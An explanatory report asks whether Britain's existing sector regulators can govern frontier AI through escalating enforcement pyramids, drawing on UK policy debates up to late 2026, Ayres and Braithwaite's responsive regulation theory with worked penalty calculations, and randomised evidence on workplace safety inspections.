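# Can existing sector regulators govern frontier AI through escalating enforcement?

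## What are frontier AI, sector regulators and enforcement pyramids?

In an enforcement pyramid, a regulator starts with advice and persuasion, and moves on to warnings, fines and finally closure only if a firm still does not comply. Inspectors of factories and banks have worked in roughly this way for decades. Regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is much newer. The British government has so far left it mostly to existing regulators for finance, workplaces, competition, privacy and online safety. Politicians, AI companies and researchers disagree about whether that can work.

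### Frontier AI

"Frontier" is a relative term. A model that leads the field this year will probably trail it next year, so any list of frontier models would need updating. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper with contributors from industry, academia and civil society, uses the term for advanced general-purpose systems and concedes that it is poorly defined. A law has to define it more precisely, for instance with a threshold of measured ability, but Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) says that rules fitted to today's leading systems date quickly, while looser wording catches businesses that pose much less risk.

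The "general-purpose" part matters more for regulators. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools by its ability to serve many purposes rather than one. This range comes from how developers train the models. An older program for reading X-rays learned from X-rays and could do nothing else. A large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and computer code, including medical textbooks, company accounts and discussions of software flaws. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and use other software.

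What a frontier AI model does depends largely on what people ask it to do and what they connect it to. The same underlying model can suggest diagnoses from a patient's notes, trade when connected to market data and a brokerage account, and look for weaknesses in a program when given its source code.

Hacking is the awkward case because finding a flaw to fix it and finding one to exploit it are nearly the same work. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots with frontier AI helped the government find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in its own systems. Earlier in 2026, the American developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusually strong ability to find and exploit flaws, only to a select group of partners. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model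 still has the skill that defenders want.

### Developers and deployers

The developer is the company that trains a model and decides whether to release it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in a product, service or workplace.

A bank might want an AI assistant to read loan applications and recommend decisions. Training a frontier model would cost far too much, so the bank pays a developer for access, writes its own instructions for the assistant and connects it to customer records. This makes the bank a deployer. It knows which applicants it turns down, but it doesn't know in detail what the model was trained on and usually can't change the model. The developer controls the training but may never see an applicant. If the assistant starts recommending against applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the cause could be the bank's instructions, the developer's training, or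 a combination that neither company can fully see. The financial regulator supervises the bank but may have no dealings with the developer.

The line between developers and deployers is not always clear. A developer that offers the public its own chatbot is also a deployer. A developer can also use a new model internally before any customer does, in which case there is no outside deployer to regulate. Some developers publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that these are difficult to control after release. Business Quarter observes that any new law would have to specify whether its duties fall on developers, deployers or both.

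### Sector regulators

A sector regulator is a public body with legal powers over one industry or one kind of harm. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises the conduct of financial firms, the Health and Safety Executive inspects workplaces, the Competition and Markets Authority deals with firms that abuse their market power, and Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act. The word "sector" is a little loose, because some regulators cover many industries. The data protection regulator, for example, oversees how both hospitals and supermarkets use personal data.

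The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a government unit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it had tested more than 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. But this influence depends on the developers' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's.

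### The enforcement pyramid

The pyramid comes from the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. Ayres and Braithwaite (1995), in *Responsive Regulation*, a book that first appeared in 1992, argued that regulators should combine persuasion with sanctions. American regulation, they thought, was often ineffective even though it was more adversarial in tone than regulation elsewhere. Their theory, responsive regulation, holds that a regulator should match its response to how the firm behaves. A typical pyramid, from the base upwards, looks like this:

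1. Persuasion: an official explains the rule and advises the firm on how to meet it.
2. A warning letter: the regulator puts the breach in writing and sets a deadline.
3. A civil penalty: the firm pays a fine, without a criminal trial.
4. A criminal penalty: prosecutors take the firm or its managers to court.
5. Suspension: the firm loses its licence for a time.
6. Revocation: the firm loses its licence for good.

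Each level of the pyramid is a rung, and its width shows how often the regulator uses it. Advice, at the wide base, is used all the time, and revocation, at the tip, hardly ever. Escalation means moving to a more severe rung because a milder one has not brought compliance. The top sanction is the most severe measure available. A regulator can move back down once the firm puts things right. The milder rungs are supposed to work largely because the firm knows that more severe ones could follow.

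If the bank's loan assistant breaks the law, the regulator can telephone, then write, then fine, and both sides know that the bank cannot trade without authorisation. Britain does not license AI developers as such, so they have no licence that a regulator could suspend. The nearest equivalent would be an order to take a model off the market. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the companies building the most powerful systems, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The Cabinet Office published his warning alongside a promise to legislate "wherever necessary". As enforcement, the warning belongs at the bottom of the pyramid, and no frontier AI statute backed it.

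### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

The policy dates from March 2023, when the UK's Conservative government published a white paper with five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a means for people to contest decisions and get redress. Existing regulators were to apply these principles in their own fields, initially without new legislation. The Tony Blair Institute saw merit in this approach because regulators that know an industry are well placed to judge how AI affects it. But it also found that many regulators lacked the necessary money, powers and technical expertise. By September 2024, the government had allocated £10 million to strengthen regulators' capabilities, compared with £400 million for the AI Safety Institute until the end of the decade.

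Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's planned laws, repeated the aim in softer words. According to press reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute, the bill then in preparation would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Sixteen companies had made such commitments at a summit in Seoul that year, promising among other things to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain how they would keep their models within them.

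The government never introduced that bill. The King's Speech of May 2026 left it out and announced a "regulating for growth" bill, which would let businesses test new products in controlled trials. In a House of Lords debate the following month (Hansard, 2026), peers from several parties asked what had happened to the promise. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that AI is a general-purpose technology, that regulators understand their own sectors, and that most AI systems should therefore be regulated "at the point of use". In January the government had written to 19 regulators asking each for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI.

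This is a reasonable answer for the loan assistant, because a financial regulator knows about lending and can judge a bad refusal whether a clerk or a model produced it. It is a weaker answer for a model that can break into computer systems. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, pressed his own government on this point, arguing that the risks of a model like Claude Mythos originate in its development, before any deployer has bought it. He said Anthropic had held that model back by choice and another company might not. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, drew the opposite lesson. Anthropic had submitted Mythos to the institute for testing without any law requiring it, and he took this as a sign that companies have commercial reasons to be careful. He also feared that more rules would favour large firms with compliance departments. One company's good conduct can't really settle whether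 companies need to be compelled.

By the autumn, ministers sounded less sure of the existing arrangements. Howse (2026) reported on 4 September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. Later that month a government spokesperson told Business Quarter that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", though the government announced no bill. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had just called for a wide-ranging AI law and a single oversight body. OpenAI backed binding British requirements for the few organisations at the frontier.

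The government then tabled a new clause on 19 October for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the security of essential services. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause as a way to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish them if they refuse. Smith's article is an opinion piece written to raise the alarm. The clause's eventual reach is hard to judge from either description because so much is left to later rules.

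The amendment did not replace the promised bill. Responding to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government again emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation, and acknowledged that the cyber bill does not fully address the wider challenges of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that there is still no timetable for a British AI law. On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that companies develop frontier AI mainly in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to their technology if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's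 *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

The United States has no general federal AI statute either, and federal agencies mostly apply older laws to AI within their own fields. In early June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on government review of new frontier models. In the Lords debate, one peer described this review as compulsory and another described it as voluntary.

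### Three tests

Existing regulators can govern frontier AI with an enforcement pyramid only if escalation changes what firms do. Regulators have little experience of this with AI companies, so most of the evidence has to come from older fields: workplace safety, finance and competition.

The regulators must also be able to act against the developer, not just the bank or hospital that uses its model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most leading models come from firms based in the United States and China, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

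Regulators also have to act in time. If they escalate step by step, they must wait at each step to see whether the firm complies, while AI development continues. Burnham read MPs a letter from the AI Security Institute, part of which Byrne (2026) reproduces in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development.

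## Why should starting softly and escalating make firms comply?

When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote their book, most regulators believed that patient persuasion got results. Most academics who studied regulators believed that firms obeyed only when disobedience cost them money, and many suspected that regulators who preferred persuasion had grown too close to the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite thought each camp was partly right, and they defended their mix of persuasion and sanctions with two arguments. The first assumes that firms care only about money, while the second starts from the observation that people in firms often care about other things as well.

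### Tit-for-tat

The argument about money comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma between a firm and a regulator, in which each gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both cheat than if neither does. The firm can serve a rule's purpose or evade the rule, and the regulator can overlook technical slips or enforce every line. In Scholz's air pollution example, if both cooperate, the firm removes 100 tons of sulphur a year at a cost of $2 million, which is low because it can use a method that the rules didn't foresee. But a firm with a lenient regulator could save more by evading the rule, and a regulator with a cooperative firm could get more sulphur removed by enforcing every line.

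If a regulator and a firm meet only once, each has reason to cheat. If they expect to keep meeting, the regulator can do better with a strategy called tit-for-tat. The regulator cooperates at first, punishes the firm as soon as it cheats, and goes back to cooperating as soon as the firm does. A firm that keeps cheating can therefore exploit the regulator's trust only once.

Robert Axelrod, whose work Scholz built on, calculated how much the future has to matter for cooperation to be stable. The weight a player puts on the next round must exceed both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), where T is the payoff for cheating a cooperative partner, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual cheating, and S for cooperating with a cheat. That weight depends on the player's impatience and its estimate of the chance that there will be a next round. A firm that never expects to see the inspector again gives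 the next round almost no weight, so this argument for starting softly fails for that firm.

### Mixed motives

The other argument comes from Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines, pharmaceutical companies and nursing homes, where he interviewed managers and watched inspections. Managers repeatedly told him that they took their legal and moral responsibilities seriously. He didn't always believe them, but he saw for-profit nursing homes agree to expensive improvements where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, which is hard to explain if firms care only about money. Other homes cut corners when it was profitable. Often the same manager was conscientious on one occasion and calculating on another, so an inspector could not sort firms into good and bad in advance.

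Treating a conscientious person as a crook can turn them into an opponent. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer who has misunderstood a rule and claimed too much. If the auditor accuses him of cheating, he resists. If the auditor assumes an honest mistake, he is more likely to apologise and pay. They connect this with psychological experiments on children and students, in which conspicuous rewards and punishments made people less likely to take on the desired behaviour as their own. From these they draw the rule of thumb that regulators should use the least pressure that will secure compliance.

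Punishment also uses up regulators' resources. Ayres and Braithwaite remark that a mining inspectorate that prosecutes by habit will spend more time in court than in mines. Firms under strict enforcement look for loopholes, regulators write more rules to close them, and the rulebook grows without making anyone safer. Ayres and Braithwaite think regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion anyway where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

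If a regulator relies on persuasion alone, cheats will exploit it and honest firms will notice. Chester Bowles estimated from his experience at the American price-control office during the Second World War that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The remaining 75 per cent would probably obey too, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. These figures are one official's impression, but they explain why a theory that relies mainly on persuasion also needs punishment. The regulator punishes evaders partly so that most other firms remain willing to comply.

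Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite saw safety directors at mines take an inspector aside to point out a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix. An inspector who acts like a policeman from the start hears little of this, so the regulator has less information to use if it later needs to be tough.

### Why the top of the pyramid matters at the bottom

Ayres and Braithwaite's ideal regulator is a "benign big gun", polite in daily dealings and known to have formidable powers. The phrase comes from a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky. One group had enormous powers and almost never used them. The central bank could take over other banks, and the broadcasting tribunal could close a station by revoking its licence, yet commentators described the tribunal's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". Braithwaite and Grabosky could not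 measure whether these agencies achieved more than the others, but they established that strong powers and a mild approach go together in practice. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, as a theory to test, that the mild approach works because of the powers behind it.

A severe penalty is little use by itself. If a regulator's only power is to take a television station off the air, the station knows the public would not accept that for an ordinary breach, so the threat is empty. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this with juries that refuse to convict rapists because they think death is too harsh a sentence for rape. Intermediate penalties give the regulator something it can use against a small breach, and they make the threat of the next penalty credible. In *The regulatory state and beyond*, Scott uses the term "broken pyramid" for a system that has warnings at the bottom and draconian measures at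 the top, but nothing in between.

Whether firms comply depends on what they believe the regulator will do. Keith Hawkins, who studied British water pollution inspectors in the 1980s, found that the fines available to them were tiny. The inspectors relied instead on talking up the humiliation of a court appearance and giving polluters the impression that prosecution was bound to follow. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that this bluff would last long in a country as litigious as the United States, where one determined firm could go to court and expose it.

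### A worked example

An invented case makes the logic easier to check. A firm gains 100 by skipping a safeguard. The regulator has a 0.5 chance of finding out. If it does, it can impose a fine that costs the firm 40, and if the firm still doesn't install the safeguard, it can suspend the firm's licence, which costs 400. Let p be the probability that the regulator goes through with each step. It then reaches the fine with probability p and the suspension with probability p × p, so the expected penalty is:

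0.5 × (p × 40 + p² × 400)

With a resolute regulator, p is 0.8, and the expected penalty is 0.5 × (0.8 × 40 + 0.64 × 400) = 144. That is more than the 100 the firm would gain by skipping the safeguard, so it complies. With a hesitant regulator under the same law, p is 0.5, and the expected penalty is 0.5 × (0.5 × 40 + 0.25 × 400) = 60, so the firm skips the safeguard. The firm breaks even when p is about 0.66.

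The fine contributes only 16 of the 144. A regulator that fined every firm it caught but went no further would impose an average cost of 20. The fine is useful mainly as a step towards suspension. Without that step, the regulator would have to immediately suspend more than half of the firms it caught to make skipping the safeguard unprofitable, and few regulators could get away with that.

This calculation, however, assumes that the firm stays in breach all the way to suspension. A firm could instead skip the safeguard and install it only when the regulator imposed a fine. It would have a half chance of going unnoticed and keeping the gain of 100, which is worth 50 on average. Its expected fine would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = 16. Even if it lost the whole gain whenever it was caught, it would come out 34 ahead on average, because the regulator stops escalating once the firm complies.

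Langbein and Kerwin had identified a similar problem: firms often profit by delaying compliance and bargaining over it. Ayres and Braithwaite knew of this work and proposed that a firm moving up the pyramid should face more frequent inspections as well as heavier penalties. In the example, the fine alone would deter the canny firm only if the chance of detection rose above about three in four. That is plausible for a firm already under suspicion but much less so for a first offence, so the firm may well get away with one round of non-compliance before escalation deters it.

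### Sharing the work of enforcement

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed another pyramid for whole industries. At the base, the industry regulates itself. If that fails, the state moves to enforced self-regulation, then to detailed government rules with some discretion over punishment, and finally to rules with automatic punishment. A trade association therefore has a reason to discipline members whose behaviour could bring stricter regulation on the whole industry.

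Under enforced self-regulation, each company writes rules to suit its own business. The regulator approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. The company sets up an internal inspection team, and government inspectors check that this team is independent and does its job. Breaking the approved rules is an offence, just as if the government had written them. If managers overrule the inspection team, the company's compliance director commits a crime by not telling the regulator.

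The arrangement is attractive because a company's own inspectors know where to look. At one Australian drug factory that Braithwaite visited, the American parent company sent about three inspectors, unannounced, for more than a week twice a year, while the health department sent one inspector for one day a year. A quality manager at another company secretly slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether staff would report them, a test that government inspectors had no legal authority to run. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that a company better able to find its own breaches may be no more willing to act on them, and say that the arrangement is likely to help only where regulators or outside groups can check the results cheaply.

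Close, repeated contact helps a regulator and a firm to trust each other, but it also helps the firm to "capture" the regulator, meaning that officials come to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors, but that destroys the relationships on which cooperation depends. Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose "tripartism", which brings in a third party such as a trade union or an environmental group. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. Rival groups could compete for this role, which should make it harder for a firm to capture the group as well. In a workplace, for example, an elected safety representative could accompany the inspector and go to court if the inspector wrongly did nothing.

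In *Balancing Punishment and Persuasion*, an interview in The Regulatory Review, Braithwaite still says that regulators without vigorous third parties will end up captured and corrupt. He and Ayres recognised from the start that outsiders can't easily contest decisions in an industry that has to be secret, such as chemical weapons. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) also reports worries that third parties may become "shadow regulators", that people will dispute whom they represent, and that negotiations may stall.

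In his later work, John Braithwaite gave outsiders a larger role. Poor countries often can't escalate against powerful corporations, so he added a pyramid of networked escalation, in which a weak regulator enlists others, such as campaign groups and other businesses, to make up for the powers it lacks. He also added a pyramid of supports, which encourages the best firms to raise their standards and then gets the laggards to follow.

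### What the theory needs

Some of the conditions for escalation appear in Ayres and Braithwaite's book, and the rest follow from the reasoning above. There are four main ones:

- The regulator and the firm deal with each other repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking firm that the regulator will meet only once, such as a customs offender from abroad.
- The regulator can see breaches. If the chance of detection in the worked example falls from 0.5 to 0.3, even the resolute regulator's expected penalty drops from 144 to about 86, and the firm skips the safeguard.
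- The firm believes that the regulator will use the top sanction. Nearly all of the expected penalty in the example comes from the suspension.
- Somebody can repair the harm. A regulator that begins with advice accepts that some firms will commit a first breach, and perhaps a second, before it does anything severe. That is tolerable when the breach is a set of late accounts.

The last condition is the most troublesome, because some breaches could kill a great many people. Ayres and Braithwaite do allow for firms that can't be deterred. Some proprietors would rather go out of business than obey, and these irrational firms, they say, are the "loose cannons" likely to do the greatest damage. Some offences may also be so lucrative that no penalty outweighs the profit. In both cases the regulator needs what they call incapacitation, which means it stops trying to influence the firm and takes away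 its ability to operate, for example by revoking its licence.

But this comes at the end of the sequence, after persuasion and deterrence have failed. Ayres and Braithwaite reason that a regulator can rarely identify an irrational firm in advance, and that wrongly treating a normal firm as irrational would do harm. They come closer to allowing an exception for one-off dealings, where they accept that the state might be able to use automatic punishment for the most serious types of offence. They also suggest that a legislature could define a level of ecological threat that is intolerable in all circumstances, and that regulators could refuse to approve any company rules that allowed it. Such a minimum standard would limit what firms may plan to do, but it doesn't settle how an inspector should respond when a firm breaches it.

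Baldwin and Black argue that where a risk is potentially catastrophic, working up the pyramid may not be feasible, and the regulator may have to start near the top. They also note the counterargument that persuading first preserves a sense of fairness and so encourages voluntary compliance later. This has some force for taxes, but very little if the first breach is the disaster. Braithwaite's later revisions don't solve this problem because, as Baldwin and Black describe them, the regulator should still open with negotiation before choosing its next step according to whether the firm is well-meaning, calculating or incompetent.

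### Does it work?

The most direct evidence comes from a 2020 review by the regulation scholar Jeroen van der Heijden. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (1)*, he began with 1,012 peer-reviewed articles in English and kept the 65 that assessed how responsive regulation performs. Thirty of those observed its performance directly, but several described the same case, so they covered 24 distinct examples.

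Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* reports that responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight examples and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference or the outcome depended on circumstances, such as how individual inspectors applied it. The successes ranged from a substantial rise in tax revenue in Florida to slightly better compliance with human rights standards among clothing manufacturers. Half of the favourable findings included no numbers. Many of the studies also took place within five years of the change they examined, which may be too soon to see the full effect.

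Eight against six is a narrow lead, and it shouldn't be read as a success rate because the examples are only the ones researchers happened to study. Van der Heijden's own answer to whether the approach works is "it depends", and his more useful findings are about the conditions. Inspectors needed training because the strategy gives them a lot of discretion. Firms needed an explanation of what was happening, because those that didn't know the rules well could mistake escalation for bullying. The strategy should also work better when the whole industry knows that the regulator will follow through, as the worked example suggests.

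Other findings complicate the case for starting softly. Where the rule of law is weak, firms may see a friendly regulator as easy to manipulate, so the regulator may have to "go hard, go early". An early fine can sometimes show that the regulator is serious. But firms that already distrust the regulator may become more hostile when it punishes them, which can lead to a "vicious circle of antagonism". A regulator judged on escalation may also pick easy cases and avoid hard ones. A regulator would have to know the firm and the country quite well before choosing a first step.

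Braithwaite also lists *What works?* (2016), a systematic review of corporate crime deterrence by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, as evidence for his approach. Its subject is broader than the pyramid, so any support it gives to a particular order of enforcement steps is indirect. In his interview, Braithwaite calls the frequency of criminal prosecutions a weak predictor of compliance. He thinks prosecutions matter when they push firms into more serious discussions lower down the pyramid. He also says randomised trials are surprisingly scarce in the field, and without them it is hard to tell whether escalation made firms comply or whether cooperative firms were easier to regulate.

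### Objections and replies

Lawyers have worried most about fairness. Karen Yeung, as summarised by Baldwin and Black, objects that the pyramid ties punishment to a firm's attitude instead of the seriousness of what it did. A firm that causes widespread harm and then cooperates may get off lightly, while one that disputes a minor breach faces a heavy sanction. Inspectors are also inconsistent, because their responses vary with how often they deal with firms and with their personal impression of a firm's record, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive Regulation (5)* (2020).

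Ayres and Braithwaite accept that discretion needs limits. They want courts to hear appeals, and legislatures to cap the sanctions and specify which offences they can be used for. Scott suggests that regulators also publish their enforcement policies, so that firms can predict what will happen. Britain has partly done this, through a voluntary code for regulators in 1998 and a statute on enforcement and sanctions in 2008. These measures make the pyramid more predictable, but they don't resolve Yeung's complaint, because a regulator following a published policy can still treat two identical breaches differently if one firm was more polite.

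Other critics doubt that firms respond to regulators as the theory supposes. Baldwin and Black point out that competition or an industry's culture may influence a firm far more than an inspector does. If a regulator already knows that a problem comes mainly from firms that ignore advice, advising them first wastes money, and the regulator should start with a tougher measure. Braithwaite has conceded much of this by letting a firm's motives and competence affect how quickly the regulator escalates. But the regulator then has to judge motives, which is difficult because Braithwaite's own fieldwork suggests that the same manager can have several.

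Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, argues that tit-for-tat is most likely to succeed where the law matches what people in the society around the firm already think is right. An inspector's appeal to a manager's conscience depends on the manager and the manager's peers regarding the breach as wrong. If they see it as a technicality or dispute the legislator's authority, starting softly is unlikely to persuade them. This argument is broadly consistent with Ayres and Braithwaite's account of mixed motives, so it qualifies their theory more than it challenges it.

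De-escalating can be difficult too. Tit-for-tat requires a regulator to forgive, but a firm that has just been through a prosecution may not want to talk. This risk is one reason Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to escalate patiently, with plenty of warning, and to keep threats out of ordinary conversations.

The most practical objection is that regulators often don't escalate. Baldwin and Black write that regulators may lack money or evidence, fear a political backlash, or expect the courts to impose trivial fines. Several regulators may also share responsibility for one firm and send it conflicting messages. The top sanction can be so severe that nobody believes the regulator will use it, as with revoking a major utility's licence. In the worked example, each of these problems lowers p, and the penalty falls quickly because the suspension depends on p squared.

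Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, agrees that gradual escalation has proved hard to carry out, and asks why the pyramid became so popular anyway. He suggests that it appealed to officials because it gave a theoretical justification for the professional freedom they wanted. He also thinks scholars and officials reduced responsive regulation to the pyramid and neglected Ayres and Braithwaite's larger questions about regulating capitalist economies. Braithwaite would accept some of this, since he describes flexible listening as more fundamental to his theory than the pyramid.

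His answer to regulators' failure to escalate is networked escalation, in which campaign groups or businesses supply pressure that the state cannot. That can work on a firm that depends on its reputation. Scott gives the example of British inspectorates that had no power to punish public bodies, so they used the press to name and shame them. Scott calls this an imperfect invention made out of necessity, and thinks a regulator with stronger formal sanctions will still do better, other things being equal. Bad publicity may cost a firm more than a fine, but it doesn't legally require the firm to stop.

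## What does workplace safety show about persuasion and penalties?

Workplace safety is one of the few fields of regulation with randomised evidence. Safety agencies oversee thousands of similar factories, warehouses and nursing homes, employers must record injuries, and some American agencies have chosen which sites to inspect by lottery. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of inspections fairly well. They know less about what fines add, and almost nothing about the effect of moving a firm up the enforcement pyramid one level at a time.

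### Inspections chosen by lottery

A simple comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces would be misleading, because inspectors often go where there has just been an accident. Those sites were dangerous before the inspector arrived, and their injury rates tend to fall after a bad year whether or not an inspector visits.

California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that Cal/OSHA had not chosen. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, converted from the paper's logarithms,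 are wide, at about 2 to 16 per cent for injuries and about 8 to 40 per cent for costs.

Inspections did not seem to hurt business. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) estimated that they raised employment by 2.7 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 0.5 per cent fall to a 5.8 per cent rise, so large job losses are unlikely. The estimate for sales is much less precise and does not rule out a fall of 8 per cent. The safety gains lasted at least five years, the full period studied.

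In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections*, Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers never had the list it drew from, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves. CLEAR's review, written for the US Department of Labor, therefore treats the study as non-experimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate. The two groups did have similar injury records and trends before the inspections, which makes the comparison more credible.

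The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) later provided a cleaner test. Each year it listed about 10,500 workplaces with high injury rates. Local offices that couldn't visit every site on their list entered the number they could inspect, and software chose the sites, according to Johnson and colleagues' online appendix. The uninspected sites on the same list served as a true control group.

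Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports results for 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces chosen for inspection had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries (injuries that kept someone off work) in that year and the next three. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.07), slightly above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

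That 3 per cent understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA inspected only about 80 per cent of the chosen sites and also inspected 24 per cent of the others within three years. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), puts the effect of an actual inspection at 9 per cent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years. Adjusting for the missed and extra visits, by dividing 3 per cent by the 56-point difference in inspection rates, gives only about 5 per cent. The longer period and changes in method probably account for the rest of the gap. The 3 per cent figure is safer to rely on because it comes from the analysis the researchers had specified in advance.

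The number of injuries OSHA prevents depends heavily on which workplaces it inspects. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024), in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same budget if it had used prediction software to choose them.

### What a penalty adds

An OSHA inspection mixes persuasion with punishment. The inspector arrives unannounced, walks round the site, and discusses both the violations and the employer's safety system with managers. A citation follows a few weeks later, usually with a fine, which OSHA often reduces if the employer fixes the problem at once. The lotteries measure the combined effect, so they can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the fine.

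Other researchers have tried to separate the effects of persuasion and penalties by comparing inspections that ended in a penalty with inspections that didn't. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 43 studies and sorted the evidence into nine groups, rating three as strong. According to EHS Today's *Penalties Resulting from Health and Safety Inspections Reduce Workplace Injuries*, the review found strong evidence both that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and that inspections without penalties do not.

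If both findings hold, they look bad for persuasion, but "strong" probably overstates the evidence for the claim about inspections without penalties. Inspectors don't hand out penalties at random, and a site that gets none may have had little for the inspection to improve. Some visits end without a fine because the inspector found nothing, and others because the inspector found a breach and chose to start with advice, but only the second kind is the base of the pyramid.

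Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013) were far more critical of this literature in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, a review for the Cochrane Collaboration, which is known for strict standards in medicine. They included 23 studies, rated the evidence as low to very low in quality, and called the effect of fines uncertain. In small firms, penalties seemed to help in the short term but not in the medium term. One randomised trial of about 1,400 firms detected no fall in injuries after an average of 21 months. Workers interviewed in some of the studies said inspections were rare and employers could fix violations temporarily to fool the inspector, much like the firm in the earlier worked example that complies only once it is caught.

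The two reviews disagree partly because they grade evidence differently. Tompa's team gave weight to consistent results among the better studies. Cochrane reviewers mark down observational studies, even when they agree, because something other than the inspection could explain the result. Cochrane's caution seems right for fines, because no study in either review could assign penalties at random.

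The case for inspections has since become firmer. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety*, combined recent studies with older ones and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25 per cent lower risk of injury (confidence interval 3 to 43 per cent). They also estimated a 32 per cent reduction in safety violations, but that confidence interval just includes no effect. They cite a 2022 review that estimated that enforcement reduced accidents by only about 5 per cent in the long run. The American lottery results are nearer the low end of these estimates, which is probably more accurate because many of the pooled studies lacked random assignment.

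### Why small fines might work at all

The fines in these studies are small. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, puts the average OSHA fine at roughly $5,000, and Watson's model of a profit-seeking plant makes it possible to work out how little that should matter. Let C be the cost of fixing a hazard and B what the plant saves through fewer absences and compensation claims. An inspector comes with probability q, makes the plant fix the hazard anyway, and fines it F. The plant does better by fixing the hazard in advance only if:

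C − B ≤ F × q / (1 − q)

OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 per cent of workplaces a year. With q at 0.01 and F at $5,000, the right-hand side is about $50. A plant whose managers considered only money would therefore spend only about $50 more on safety than they expected to get back. Inspectors visit dangerous industries more often, but even at an inspection rate of 10 per cent the figure is only about $560.

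Yet in the studies that Mischke and colleagues reviewed, between 40 and 75 per cent of uninspected or ordinary workplaces complied with the rules. Some managers presumably overestimate the risk of a fine, and others obey because they think they should, as Ayres and Braithwaite would expect. A penalty may also make managers pay attention to safety in general, including hazards the inspector never mentioned (Mendeloff and Gray, 2005).

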